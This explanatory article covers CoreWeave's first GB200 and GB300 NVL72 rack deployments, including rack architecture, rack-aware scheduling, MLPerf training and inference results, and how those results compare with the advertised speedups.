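# CoreWeave's first deployments of Nvidia GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 racks

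## The GB200 NVL72 rack and its launch on CoreWeave in February 2025

CoreWeave is a cloud company from Livingston, New Jersey, that rents out computers built around Nvidia's GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. In February 2025 it announced that it was the first cloud provider to make the GB200 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 Nvidia GPUs into one machine, generally available. In July 2025 it announced the first deployment of the rack's successor, the GB300 NVL72.

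CoreWeave's three founders, former commodity traders, moved from cryptocurrency to AI data centers after the crash of 2018, according to The Next Platform's *CoreWeave's 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds*. When CoreWeave filed for its stock market listing in March 2025, it had 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centers, and Nvidia owned 1.21% of the company, as Fortune (2025) reported. Most of those GPUs were H100s from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which preceded the GB200's Blackwell generation. Wheatley (2026) reported in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that CoreWeave's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, up 168% in a year, and its net loss was $709 million.

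Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. According to Verdict, they include Lambda, Nebius, Nscale and Crusoe, and Nvidia both supplies neoclouds and invests in them. Hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, compete with neoclouds and also rent from them.

A GB200 NVL72 rack holds 18 nodes, each a separate computer with four Blackwell GPUs and two Nvidia Grace CPUs. According to Nvidia's description of the design, nine switch trays and a set of copper cables connect all 72 GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's fastest link. GPUs connected this way form an NVLink domain, which in the usual H100 server included only the eight GPUs of a single node. The new rack needs liquid cooling because it can draw up to 120 kilowatts, three times as much as a Hopper rack, according to figures in Shilov's *Dell ships first Nvidia Blackwell server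 racks*. Data travels between racks over InfiniBand, a slower network, at 400 gigabits per second for each GPU.

A company that says it was "first" with such a machine may mean any of four stages:

- **Shipped:** the manufacturer has sent a rack to the buyer.
- **Brought up:** engineers have installed the rack, powered it on and tested it until it runs correctly.
- **Generally available:** the cloud offers the rack to customers at large, and not only to selected testers.
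- **Running at scale for customers:** customers are doing their own work on large numbers of the GPUs. Nvidia's Buck, in *Thousands of NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs Now Live at CoreWeave*, had this stage in mind in April 2025 when calling CoreWeave "one of the first" to reach it.

### November 2024: one rack from Dell

CoreWeave announced in November 2024 that it had brought up a GB200 NVL72 cluster. Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Deploys NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 Cluster* (2024) is dated 19 November. In its announcement, CoreWeave called itself one of the first major cloud providers to bring up such a cluster and said that general availability was still to come. In a post on X that Shilov quotes, it claimed the first GB200 NVL72 "from Dell". Dell is one of several manufacturers that build racks to Nvidia's design, so the first Dell rack was not necessarily the first GB200 NVL72 anywhere.

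Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, also qualified his claim, writing that Dell was shipping the industry's first "enterprise-ready" racks of this type. Three weeks after the bring-up news, Dell (2024) issued a press release about the shipment. In it, Dell identified the hardware as PowerEdge XE9712 servers in its IR7000 rack and announced a wider supply agreement, under which CoreWeave "will receive" more such racks. According to a footnote, that order was in Dell's backlog of booked but undelivered orders. So in December 2024, CoreWeave had at least one working rack and was waiting for others. Shilov expected early shipments to be small because the first Blackwell GPUs came from a version of the chip with a low manufacturing yield.

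The rack stood in a data center run by Switch, which confirmed this on its website when it later announced the GB300 rack. *CoreWeave Unveils First Dell XE9712 GB200 NVL-72 System*, an article in the trade publication StorageReview, describes a room that can supply and cool up to one megawatt per rack, about eight times what an NVL72 draws, with three quarters of the cooling done by liquid piped directly to the chips. Few data centers had comparable power and cooling, and Shilov warned that cloud companies might have to redesign their server rooms to install these racks.

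A week after the first pictures, CoreWeave published a live demonstration with three tests. The first was an "all-reduce", in which every GPU contributes data, the system adds it up, and every GPU receives the total. Training runs repeat this operation constantly, and it puts the NVLink connections under load. In the second test, the GPUs multiplied large matrices, the basic arithmetic of AI models. The third was a short training job with Megatron, Nvidia's software for training large language models, which CoreWeave ran through the same cloud services that customers would later use. As the load on the GPUs rose, the coolant came back warmer and the rack's cooling unit adjusted its output.

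All of this is good evidence that the rack worked, but it doesn't show how fast the rack was, because CoreWeave's written account gives no scores for the tests.

Data Center Dynamics reported that the cluster in the demonstration "delivered up to 1.4 exaFLOPS", or 1.4 billion billion calculations per second. That is about the rated performance of one rack. CoreWeave had given the figure as "per rack", and Nvidia's specifications for the rack list 1,440 petaFLOPS, or 1.44 exaFLOPS. The tests also ran on 72 GPUs, the number in one rack, so the "cluster" appears to have been a single rack.

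The figure is generous even for one rack. It is a theoretical peak for FP4, a format that stores each number in four bits, and it applies only when a developer has prepared a model so that the chip can skip many of the zeros. Nvidia also lists a "dense" value of 720 petaFLOPS, for which the chip carries out every multiplication. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, lists only the dense rate of 10 petaFLOPS per GPU, which also comes to 720 petaFLOPS for 72 GPUs.

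### January 2025: an agreement with IBM

In a press release dated 15 January 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced IBM as its first named customer for the new racks. IBM would use a GB200 supercomputer on CoreWeave's cloud to train the next generation of its Granite family of open-source language models for businesses. Because IBM rents out GPUs on its own cloud, its choice of CoreWeave is more significant than that of a start-up with no alternative.

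The announcement concerned "plans to deliver" the machine, according to StorageReview's *CoreWeave Partners With IBM to Deliver Grace Blackwell Superchip-Enabled AI Supercomputer*. Data Center Dynamics noted that the two companies did not disclose which data centers they would use or how many clusters IBM would get. They did say that IBM would supply the storage, which CoreWeave would also offer to its other customers. The agreement shows demand for the racks before the launch, but IBM's cluster was not yet running in January and went into use later.

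### What went on sale on 4 February 2025

CoreWeave (2025) announced general availability of GB200 NVL72 instances on 4 February 2025, eleven weeks after the bring-up news. An instance is the unit in which a cloud rents out computers. CoreWeave claimed to be the first cloud provider to make these instances generally available, whereas the earlier news had called it only "one of" the first. Nvidia's Salvator made a broader claim in *NVIDIA Blackwell Now Generally Available in the Cloud*, crediting CoreWeave with the first general availability of the whole Blackwell platform.

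Nvidia was in a position to know whether CoreWeave was first, because it had supplied the chips to every competing cloud, but it was also a CoreWeave shareholder with an interest in the publicity. Data Center Dynamics, which had no stake, attributed the "first" to CoreWeave and noted that Lambda and Microsoft had already deployed GB200 hardware of some kind. Those deployments were at an earlier stage than general availability, so they don't contradict CoreWeave's claim if "generally available" is read strictly.

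In its launch post, CoreWeave told customers that they could start provisioning immediately in a single region, US-WEST-01, by requesting an instance named gb200-4x. In the press release, it instead invited interested customers to get in touch. CoreWeave's current documentation places the zone US-WEST-01A in Nevada and lists it as open to all customers (CoreWeave), though access to such zones is generally "subject to capacity" (CoreWeave), an important condition for scarce hardware. General availability meant that any customer could request the racks, with no guarantee that any would be available.

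One gb200-4x instance is one node of the rack. CoreWeave's *GB200 NVL72-powered instances* lists what it contains:

| Component | In one gb200-4x instance |
| --- | --- |
| GPUs | 4, with 186 GB of memory each |
| CPUs | 2 Grace processors, 144 cores in all |
| Main memory | 960 GB |
| Local storage | 30.72 TB |

Customers got the node as "bare metal", which means their programs run directly on the hardware, without a hypervisor, the software clouds usually use to divide one machine among several users. Programs run faster without it, and separate Nvidia processors on the network side keep customers isolated from one another. Customers started and managed their programs through the CoreWeave Kubernetes Service, a managed version of Kubernetes, which is a widely used open-source system for running software across many computers.

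In practice, the smallest purchase may have been larger than four GPUs. According to CoreWeave's documentation from April and September 2026, customers can request these instances only in full racks of 18 nodes (CoreWeave). The February 2025 announcements include no such minimum. If the rule applied from the start, the smallest purchase was 72 GPUs, which would have excluded most small customers regardless of how open the region was.

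### Why the software needed a map of the racks

CoreWeave needed new software as well as new plumbing to rent out these racks. The software had to account for GPUs sending data 18 times as fast within a rack as between racks. Inside a rack, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, or 1.8 terabytes per second counting both directions. Between racks, it can send 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second over InfiniBand.

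When developers spread a large model over many GPUs, some of those GPUs have to exchange results at every step. If the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to nodes, splits such a group between two racks, the exchange runs at the slower speed between racks and expensive chips sit idle. A scheduler that uses only a list of free nodes will regularly split groups this way.

Slurm, a scheduler common on supercomputers, had an older method that favored nearby nodes for each job but used scattered ones if that let the job start sooner. This was a sensible compromise while the penalty for scattering was small. For the new racks, Nvidia worked with Slurm's developer, SchedMD, on a stricter method, which Nvidia explains in a guide to "block scheduling". An administrator lists the 18 nodes of each rack as one block, and any job that fits into a block gets all its nodes from the same block.

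When all of a job's nodes must be in the same rack, a 16-node job has to wait until a single rack has 16 free nodes, even if 40 are free across the cluster. Users can loosen this rule by stating how many nodes need to be together. For example, a 12-node job that only needs its nodes in groups of four can start across three racks.

CoreWeave built support for this method into its own version of Slurm before the launch, and its Kubernetes service labeled each node with its NVLink domain. Customers could then place their jobs by rack with either system.

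Faulty nodes are harder to replace for the same reason. In an ordinary cluster, the operator can substitute any spare node. Here, a spare in another rack is outside the NVLink domain, so technicians have to physically swap the node within the rack. CoreWeave advises customers to plan for up to two missing nodes per rack, and takes the whole rack out of service if more than two fail. Nvidia likewise suggests using groups of 16 nodes rather than 18.

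Two spare nodes per rack are about right. If 2.5% of nodes are down at any time and they fail independently, there is about a 63% chance that all 18 nodes in a rack are working and about a 99% chance that at least 16 are. A customer whose job needs complete racks would therefore find more than a third of them unusable at any given moment. Almost all racks would be usable for a job that needs only 16 nodes in each, though this leaves up to eight of the 72 GPUs idle or free for smaller jobs.

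The 2.5% comes from an Nvidia simulation of 5,000 nodes and 15,000 jobs over seven days. Nvidia found that, with well-chosen group sizes, rack-aware scheduling kept GPU utilization within about 1% of the level under a scheduler that ignored racks. Nvidia sells the hardware and chose the mix of jobs, but the result suggests that an operator with enough small jobs to fill the gaps can manage the racks' rigid structure.

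### How many racks were running

CoreWeave wrote that its InfiniBand network supported "clusters up to 110,000 GPUs", and Salvator repeated the figure. A cluster of that size would need about 1,528 racks of 72 GPUs each.

The figure of 110,000 GPUs is a limit of the network design, and CoreWeave was probably running far fewer on 4 February 2025. Neither CoreWeave's press release nor its launch post gave the number of racks, and Nvidia did not disclose it either. A cluster of 110,000 GPUs would have equaled 44% of the 250,000 that CoreWeave reported for its whole fleet, most of which were H100s. At 120 kilowatts per rack, it would also have drawn about 183 megawatts. All of CoreWeave's data centers together had 70 megawatts in 2023, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave's S-1*. The Next Platform, working from the same stock market filing, wrote only that CoreWeave had taken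 delivery of "some of the first" NVL72 systems.

CoreWeave also said in the filing that it could make the newest chips available to customers in as little as two weeks after receiving them. For the GB200 NVL72, at least eleven weeks passed between the arrival of the first rack and general availability. The two statements are compatible, since two weeks is a best case, the first rack of a new design takes longer to deploy than later ones, and selected customers may have had access earlier.

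### The advertised speedups

CoreWeave also advertised large gains over previous generations of hardware:

- up to 30 times faster real-time inference (running a finished model to answer requests) with large language models
- up to 25 times lower total cost of ownership, and 25 times less energy, for real-time inference
- up to 4 times faster training of large language models

These are advertised maximums that CoreWeave had not measured on its own cluster. Nvidia's product material lists the same figures, labeled "projected performance" in the small print. Nvidia (2025) still used that label in the data sheet it issued in the month of the launch.

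The 30-fold figure comes from a single comparison. Nvidia considered a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and long inputs of 32,768 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), and required that each user receive a new token every 50 milliseconds. It projected 116 tokens per second for each GPU in the GB200 rack, against 3.5 for each H100. The H100s were in separate eight-GPU servers connected by InfiniBand, so running a model too big for one server meant sending data over that slower network within a tight time limit. The GB200 could also calculate in the four-bit format, which the H100 doesn't support.

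The comparison combines a new chip, a lower-precision number format and a much larger NVLink domain, on a task that benefits from all three. It fairly represents the rack's intended use, but a customer whose model fit on one H100 server, or who didn't need instant answers, had little reason to expect a speedup close to 30-fold.

The training figure, also a projection, is based on a more even comparison of 4,096 H100 servers with 456 of the new racks, or about 32,800 GPUs on each side, training a model of the same size. Nvidia later reported a training gain of more than 2.6 times in MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons.

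## GB200 clusters in use: customers and MLPerf results

In April 2025, two months after the launch, Nvidia's Buck wrote that thousands of Blackwell GPUs were live at CoreWeave and that IBM, Cohere and Mistral AI were already training and running models on its GB200 racks. That spring CoreWeave also entered the racks in two rounds of MLPerf, which produced the first speed results checked by anyone outside CoreWeave and Nvidia.

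### Three early customers

By April, IBM was training its next Granite models on the cluster it had agreed on with CoreWeave in January, and CoreWeave was expanding the cluster to thousands of GPUs. IBM gave no performance figure, but Sriram Raghavan, vice president of AI at IBM Research, said IBM was excited to see what acceleration the racks could bring.

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, was developing North, a platform for building AI agents that carry out office tasks. Buck reported that Cohere was training 100-billion-parameter models with up to 3 times the performance of Hopper GPUs, before it had adapted its software to Blackwell. Mistral, a Paris company that develops open-source models, was receiving its first thousand Blackwell GPUs. Its chief technology officer, Thimothee Lacroix, reported that performance in training dense models, which use all their parameters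 for every token, had doubled before Mistral tuned its software.

Nvidia, which sells the chips, published these customer claims. Lacroix's figure is a direct quotation, but Cohere's threefold figure is in Nvidia's words, and the accompanying quotation from Autumn Moulder, Cohere's vice president of engineering, gives no number. Buck didn't say how many GPUs either customer had compared, or which Hopper chip. He gave Cohere's gain as "up to" threefold, which makes it a best case, though Nvidia dropped "up to" a year later in *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. Mistral's claim is easier to believe because MLPerf results in June showed nearly the same gain on a dense model.

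### 800 tokens per second on four GPUs

MLPerf Inference measures how quickly a system answers requests with a trained model. On 2 April 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced a score of 800 tokens per second on Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open model with 405 billion parameters. The test ran on one four-GPU instance, so each GPU produced about 200 tokens per second. CoreWeave was the first cloud provider to submit a GB200 result.

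CoreWeave calculated that this was 2.86 times the speed of an H200, a later Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. One of its July 2025 posts gave the H100 as the baseline instead, apparently by mistake. In a footnote to a 2026 post, CoreWeave specified that the comparison was per GPU, against an entry with eight H200s. It credited that entry to Nvidia, but its April 2025 press release had listed the same entry number for a CoreWeave H200 system.

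Part of the gain came from the number format. Nvidia reported that Blackwell entries on this test used four-bit numbers, which double the chip's peak speed compared with the eight-bit numbers the H200s used. This is a fair advantage for a customer, since the answers still had to meet MLPerf's accuracy requirement. CoreWeave's score was for the "offline" scenario, in which the system has all the requests at the start and no user is waiting for a reply.

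Because the test ran on one node, it provides little evidence about the 72-GPU NVLink domain. Nvidia entered a full rack, which reached 13,886 tokens per second according to *NVIDIA Blackwell platform sets new performance benchmark in MLPerf Inference v5.0*. That is about 193 tokens per second per GPU, close to CoreWeave's per-GPU result.

Nvidia also reported a gain of "up to 30x" from this round, the same number it advertised for the rack, but it calculated the two differently. The MLPerf figure compares a rack of 72 GPUs with a server of eight, and the gain per GPU was at most 3.4 times. The advertised figure was a projected gain per GPU under a limit of 50 milliseconds per token. MLPerf's "server" scenario for this model allows 175 milliseconds, so the benchmark didn't test the advertised claim.

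### How the training benchmark works

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark, added a test based on Llama 3.1 405B in version 5.0, the round published in June 2025. Twenty organizations, including IBM for the first time, submitted 201 results across all the tests in that round. According to Nvidia, every entry on the Llama 3.1 405B test used Nvidia GPUs, so those results compare only Nvidia systems.

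The test covers a small part of what training such a model involves. According to MLCommons' *About MLPerf Training*, the organizers start from Meta's finished model because starting from scratch would take far too long, and when they tried starting from an early stage of training, the results varied too much from run to run. To give the model something to learn, they replace its tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, so that it has to adapt to an unfamiliar division of words. Training stops when the model's log perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls to 5.6. Each company runs the test three times and reports the median.

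MLPerf timing starts only after the software has loaded and warmed up. In a fine-tuning example that Nvidia published, this preparation took 149 seconds and the timed part took 91. The benchmark is useful for comparing speeds, but it doesn't show how a cluster performs over weeks of continuous work, when hardware failures become routine. A half-hour run therefore can't confirm CoreWeave's advertised claim that customers spend up to 96% of cluster time on useful training.

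### Carina, the cluster built for IBM

CoreWeave ran its largest MLPerf entry on Carina, the cluster it had built for IBM. According to CoreWeave, the run used 2,496 Blackwell GPUs in 39 racks, with 64 active GPUs in each, and Nvidia contributed technical expertise. CoreWeave therefore had at least 39 GB200 racks running by early June 2025. Fully used, those racks hold 2,808 GPUs, under 3% of the 110,000 that CoreWeave had described as its network's limit.

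CoreWeave, IBM and Nvidia submitted times for five cluster sizes. The last two columns are calculated from those times. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. Scaling efficiency is the speedup over 512 GPUs as a share of the ideal speedup, where doubling the number of GPUs halves the time.

| Active GPUs | Time in minutes | GPU-hours | Scaling efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 121.1 | 1,033 | 100% |
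| 1,024 | 62.1 | 1,060 | 98% |
| 1,536 | 42.46 | 1,087 | 95% |
| 2,048 | 32.6 | 1,113 | 93% |
| 2,496 | 27.33 | 1,137 | 91% |

Going from 512 to 2,496 GPUs, a 4.875-fold increase, raised the speed 4.43 times, which gives the 91% scaling efficiency that CoreWeave advertised. IBM could therefore finish the same job in less than a quarter of the time for 10% more GPU-hours. Nvidia's Dave Salvator told reporters that engineers are usually happy with 70%, according to Fierce Sensors' *Latest MLPerf result bolsters Nvidia Gigawatt AI Factories pitch*.

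Small differences between neighboring rows are weak evidence, because MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* puts the remaining variation in language-model times at very roughly 5% in either direction. The steady decline across all five sizes is more convincing than any single step.

### Why eight GPUs in every rack sat out

Llama 3.1 405B is too large to train on one GPU, so engineers have to decide which GPU does which part of the work. Nvidia (2025) gives the division for the largest run as 4 × 2 × 8 × 39:

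- **Tensor parallelism, 4:** four GPUs share the calculations inside each layer of the model.
- **Context parallelism, 2:** each text of 8,192 tokens is split into two halves, on separate GPUs.
- **Pipeline parallelism, 8:** the layers form eight successive stages, and each stage passes its results to the next.
- **Data parallelism, 39:** 39 copies of the model train on different texts and combine what they have learned after each step.

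Multiplying the first three numbers gives 64, the number of GPUs needed for one copy of the model. Each copy fits in a single rack, and the 39 copies occupy 39 racks. GPUs within a copy often have to wait for one another's results, so they need NVLink to exchange data quickly. Data exchange between copies is less urgent, and much of it can happen while the GPUs are still calculating. Only the traffic between copies used InfiniBand, which is 18 times slower than NVLink.

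Microsoft later used the same approach on a larger cluster. Traffic between racks added only about 20 milliseconds to a 1.27-second training step, according to *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026), a post on the company's blog. Azure's network carried twice as much data per GPU as CoreWeave's, so the delay on Carina may have been longer.

With 64 GPUs in use, the remaining eight in each rack were too few to hold another copy of the model. Using them would have required either dividing the model less conveniently or splitting a copy across two racks and sending its time-sensitive traffic over the slower network between them. Leaving the eight GPUs free also kept two spare nodes in each rack, which Nvidia and CoreWeave both recommend in case of failures.

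Across 39 racks, 312 GPUs (11%) were idle. MLPerf doesn't count them, but a customer who can rent only full racks has to pay for them. Including them raises the total for the largest run from 1,137 GPU-hours to 1,279.

### Was it the largest and the fastest?

In its press release of 4 June 2025, CoreWeave (2025) correctly called the run the largest MLPerf Training submission on Blackwell, but in its blog post it wrongly described the run as "the largest MLPerf Training submission ever recorded". Genkina reported in *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* (IEEE Spectrum) that the largest entry in the same round used 8,192 GPUs and that entries in earlier rounds had used more than 10,000. In the blog post, CoreWeave also mentioned its own entry of 3,584 H100s in an earlier round and argued that Carina surpassed it in computing power, though not in the number of GPUs.

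Two other size claims depend on a narrow choice of rivals. CoreWeave wrote that its entry was "34x larger" than the only other GB200 submission from a cloud provider. That submission used one rack with 72 GPUs, and 2,496 divided by 72 is 34.7. CoreWeave's *Accelerating AI Leadership* raised the figure to "39X". CoreWeave didn't explain the change, but 2,496 divided by 64, the number of active GPUs in each of its own racks, is exactly 39.

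That second post also dropped the restriction to GB200 systems and compared Carina with the next cluster from any cloud provider. The figure of 39 times is wrong for that comparison, because Nebius, another neocloud, submitted a cluster of 1,024 H200s in the same round. Carina was therefore at most 2.4 times as large as the next cloud entry. CoreWeave's *MLPerf v6.0 Results* still describes the company's 2025 cluster as 34 times larger than "the next largest submission", with no restriction. Even among Blackwell systems, Carina was about five times as large as Nvidia's 512-GPU entry.

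Coverage of the speed results is inconsistent. Genkina wrote that Blackwell GPUs had the fastest time on every test. Nvidia, however, lists an entry of its own as the fastest on Llama 3.1 405B, at 20.8 minutes compared with Carina's 27.33.

That entry must have used Hopper GPUs. xpu.pub's *Mario Kart with Llamas*, an analysis of the MLCommons results, lists Nvidia entries on this test with 512 to 8,192 H100s. Nvidia's own Blackwell entry had only 512 GPUs, and a Blackwell cluster of that size needed about two hours. In a post about the following round, Nvidia (2025) confirmed that June's largest Blackwell entry used 2,496 GPUs, and called its new time of 10 minutes 2.7 times faster than June's best on Blackwell. That puts June's best at about 27 minutes, which matches the 27.33-minute result rather than the 20.8-minute one. The 2,496-GPU maximum also rules out xpu.pub's statement that CoreWeave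 tested up to 8,192 Blackwell GPUs.

The fastest time in the round almost certainly came from 8,192 H100s, so Genkina's statement is wrong for this test. Nvidia's wording was accurate but easy to misread, because it credited "the NVIDIA platform", which includes both generations, in an article with Blackwell in its title. The H100s were faster because there were more of them. Their 20.8-minute run used about 2,840 GPU-hours, 2.5 times as many as Carina's.

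CoreWeave also claimed that Carina saves space and energy, estimating that matching it with H100s would take about 156 racks, four times as many as Carina uses. The saving in floor space is real, but each new rack can draw three times as much power as a Hopper rack. By that ratio, Carina would need about a quarter less power than the H100 cluster. Nobody measured this, because only Lenovo submitted power data in the round.

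### The gain over Hopper

The fairest comparison for Carina is with Hopper clusters of about the same size. Its 2,496 GPUs were 2.1 times as fast as 2,560 H100s, and 2,048 of them were 2.15 times as fast as 2,048 H100s. CoreWeave reported a twofold speedup over the H200 at both 512 and 1,024 GPUs. Nvidia reported a 2.2-fold speedup at 512 GPUs, from 269.12 minutes on Hopper to 121.09 on Blackwell. Counting the idle GPUs in Carina's racks would reduce its per-GPU advantage over the H100 to about 1.9 times.

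These results are about half the fourfold training speedup CoreWeave advertised at launch. The xpu.pub analysis called a factor of two "a bit worse than we expected". Nvidia's larger figure of 2.6 came from training Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on eight GPUs, although Fierce Sensors attributed it to Llama.

The fourfold speedup was a projection for a model more than four times as large, on about 13 times as many GPUs. Larger models benefit more from fast links, so the benchmark doesn't disprove the projection. Still, no MLPerf result from this round came close to it, and a customer training a model of Llama's size had good reason to plan for a twofold speedup.

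In the benchmark, Nvidia reported a training speed of up to 1,960 teraFLOPS, evidently per GPU. This is about a tenth of the advertised peak of 20,000 teraFLOPS per GPU (1.44 exaFLOPS per rack), which assumes four-bit numbers and skipped zeros. The limit for eight-bit calculation without skipping zeros is about 5,000 teraFLOPS per GPU, and training reached 39% of that.

### Faster times since June 2025

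Carina's time was the Blackwell record until November 2025, when Nvidia trained the same model to the same target in 10 minutes with 5,120 Blackwell GPUs. Most of the improvement came from using about twice as many GPUs, and the rest came from software. Nvidia had switched most of the training to a four-bit format, which the June results hadn't used. With 2,560 GPUs, about as many as Carina has, Nvidia finished in 18.79 minutes. Each GPU did 42% more work than Blackwell GPUs had in June, and the run was 3 times as fast as one on an equal number of Hopper GPUs.

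Microsoft's Azure took the record in June 2026 with 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GPUs in 128 GB200 racks, again with 64 GPUs per rack. In the same round, CoreWeave reached 9.77 minutes with 4,096 GPUs of the newer GB300 generation. Azure's run was 2.9 times as fast as Nvidia's H100 entry from a year earlier, which used the same number of GPUs. The newer chips and a year of software improvements both contributed to the speedup.

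## The first GB300 NVL72 rack in July 2025 and what followed

On 3 July 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced that it was the first AI cloud provider to deploy the GB300 NVL72, the successor to the racks in Carina. The installation was probably a single rack. Less than a year later, CoreWeave ran a training benchmark on 8,192 GB300 GPUs.

Dell assembled and tested the first GB300 NVL72 rack, which it built from the same PowerEdge XE9712 server line as the GB200 rack of November 2024. Switch again provided the data center. Vertiv, a maker of power and cooling equipment, supplied the unit that removes heat from the rack's coolant. CoreWeave ran the rack and connected it to its own cloud software.

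According to Vertiv, a GB300 rack draws about 140 kilowatts at full load, compared with up to 120 for a GB200 rack. Vertiv's unit can transfer 121 kilowatts from the coolant to the building's water, so the remaining 19 kilowatts or so presumably leave the rack as warm air. ServeTheHome's *Dell and CoreWeave Show Off First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack* puts the design limit of Switch's enclosures at about 2 megawatts each, roughly 14 times what a GB300 rack draws.

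### How much CoreWeave installed

None of the four companies gave a rack count. Dell wrote of an "initial rack deployment" and said CoreWeave planned to bring more GB300 servers online during the year. ServeTheHome, an independent hardware site, also described the delivery as one rack and called it "more of an early rack", when many GB200 installations were still under way. The site put the price of a GB200 rack at about $3.7 million and expected the GB300 to cost more.

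Other descriptions suggest a larger installation. CoreWeave's press release uses the plural "systems", and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time* calls it a "cluster". But neither gives a rack count above one, and Dell's wording is the most specific, so the best estimate is one rack of 72 GPUs.

CoreWeave's announcement was also ambiguous about what customers could do with the rack. CoreWeave said in the press release that it had deployed the hardware "for customers", but in a blog post of the same period it called the event an "industry-first bring-up" and promised updates "as we move towards broader availability". The rack was running, but CoreWeave was not yet offering it to customers generally.

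Dell claimed to be the first manufacturer to ship a GB300 NVL72. It also wrote that it had been the first to ship the GB200 NVL72, dropping the qualifier "enterprise-ready" that it had used in 2024.

### What changed from the GB200 rack

Both racks join 72 GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs with the same generation of NVLink. The main differences are in memory, four-bit arithmetic and the network between racks:

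| Per rack, unless noted | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU memory | 13.4 TB | 20–21 TB |
| FP4 (four-bit) speed, dense | 720 petaFLOPS | 1,080 petaFLOPS |
| FP4 speed, skipping zeros | 1,440 petaFLOPS | 1,440 petaFLOPS |
| FP8 (eight-bit) speed, dense | 360 petaFLOPS | 360 petaFLOPS |
| Network speed per GPU | 400 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s |

CoreWeave and Nvidia give different memory figures for the GB300 rack because they count differently. Each GPU has 288 GB installed, or 20.7 TB per rack, which CoreWeave rounded up to 21 TB. Nvidia now lists 20 TB, which matches the 278 GB per GPU that SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* counts as usable.

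The GB300 rack is rated 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 on dense calculations, which don't skip zeros. With zeros skipped, the two racks have the same rated peak. The published figures are easy to misread because they mix these measures. CoreWeave had advertised 1.44 exaFLOPS for the GB200 with zeros skipped, while Tom's Hardware reported the GB300's dense speed of 1.1 exaFLOPS, which makes the newer rack look about a quarter slower. Nvidia labels both values in its specifications for the DGX GB300, its own-brand version of the rack.

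The 1.5-fold gain applies only to four-bit calculations. According to SemiAnalysis, eight-bit and 16-bit speeds are unchanged from the GB200. Tom's Hardware quotes the four-bit and eight-bit speeds together and then says performance is 50% higher, which could suggest that both increased. A customer training in an eight-bit format would get more memory and a faster network from the new rack, but no increase in rated computing speed.

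The faster network makes it less costly to spread a job over several racks, because it cuts NVLink's speed advantage from 18-fold to nine-fold.

CoreWeave and Nvidia list 18 BlueField-3 network processors in the rack, one per node, while Tom's Hardware and Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Implements NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 in Cloud* (2025) list 36. The lower number is more credible because it comes from the operator and the manufacturer. Nvidia describes the processors as "dual-port", so 36 may be a count of ports.

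### The "50x" claim

CoreWeave advertised a 50-fold increase in output for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. CoreWeave's *The new era of AI is here* and Vertiv both give Hopper as the baseline. In its press release, CoreWeave called Hopper the "previous generation", although the GB200's Blackwell generation came between Hopper and the GB300.

The 50-fold figure appears to be the product of two other advertised maximums, a 10-fold gain in responsiveness for each user and a 5-fold gain in throughput per watt, which makes it hard to use. By CoreWeave's numbers, a customer would get up to 5 times as many tokens from the same electricity, and each user would receive them faster.

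CoreWeave's own test of DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, showed a much smaller gain. Four GB300 GPUs delivered more than 6 times the throughput per GPU of 16 H100s, or more than 1.5 times the total throughput. CoreWeave attributed the gain to the GB300's larger memory and faster links, which let it split the model across four GPUs instead of 16, so the GPUs had to exchange less data.

The test doesn't disprove the 50-fold claim, since CoreWeave published neither response times nor power use, but it is still a better guide for a customer moving from H100s, because CoreWeave ran a real model on both systems.

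### Rental from August 2025

Customers could rent the new racks from 19 August 2025, 47 days after the announcement, according to CoreWeave's release notes (2025). CoreWeave described the instances as available in "select Regions" but listed only one location, US-WEST-01A, the Nevada zone where it also offers the GB200. It described each instance as a full rack of 72 GPUs and asked customers to contact its sales team.

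The same step had taken 77 days for the GB200. CoreWeave probably moved faster with the GB300 because the rack had the same basic layout and the company had already written the software for placing jobs by rack and replacing faulty nodes.

### Customers and cluster sizes

The first customer CoreWeave named was Moonvalley, which develops AI for filmmaking. Naeem Talukdar, Moonvalley's chief executive, called the bring-up "incredibly exciting" and a "major enabler" for AI-driven filmmaking in the July announcement. Converge Digest concluded that Moonvalley was among the rack's first users, but Talukdar didn't say Moonvalley was running anything on it.

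Much larger agreements followed in the autumn. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand* (2025) reported on 30 September that CoreWeave would supply Meta with up to $14.2 billion of computing power. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said the deal included access to GB300 systems. The number of racks can't be calculated from the dollar amount, which may also cover other hardware.

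In October, CoreWeave (2025) announced a GB300 cluster with more than 40,000 GPUs for Poolside, a start-up that develops AI models for writing software. The cluster would have required at least 556 racks. CoreWeave also planned to become the main tenant of Horizon, a data center campus that Poolside wanted to build in Texas.

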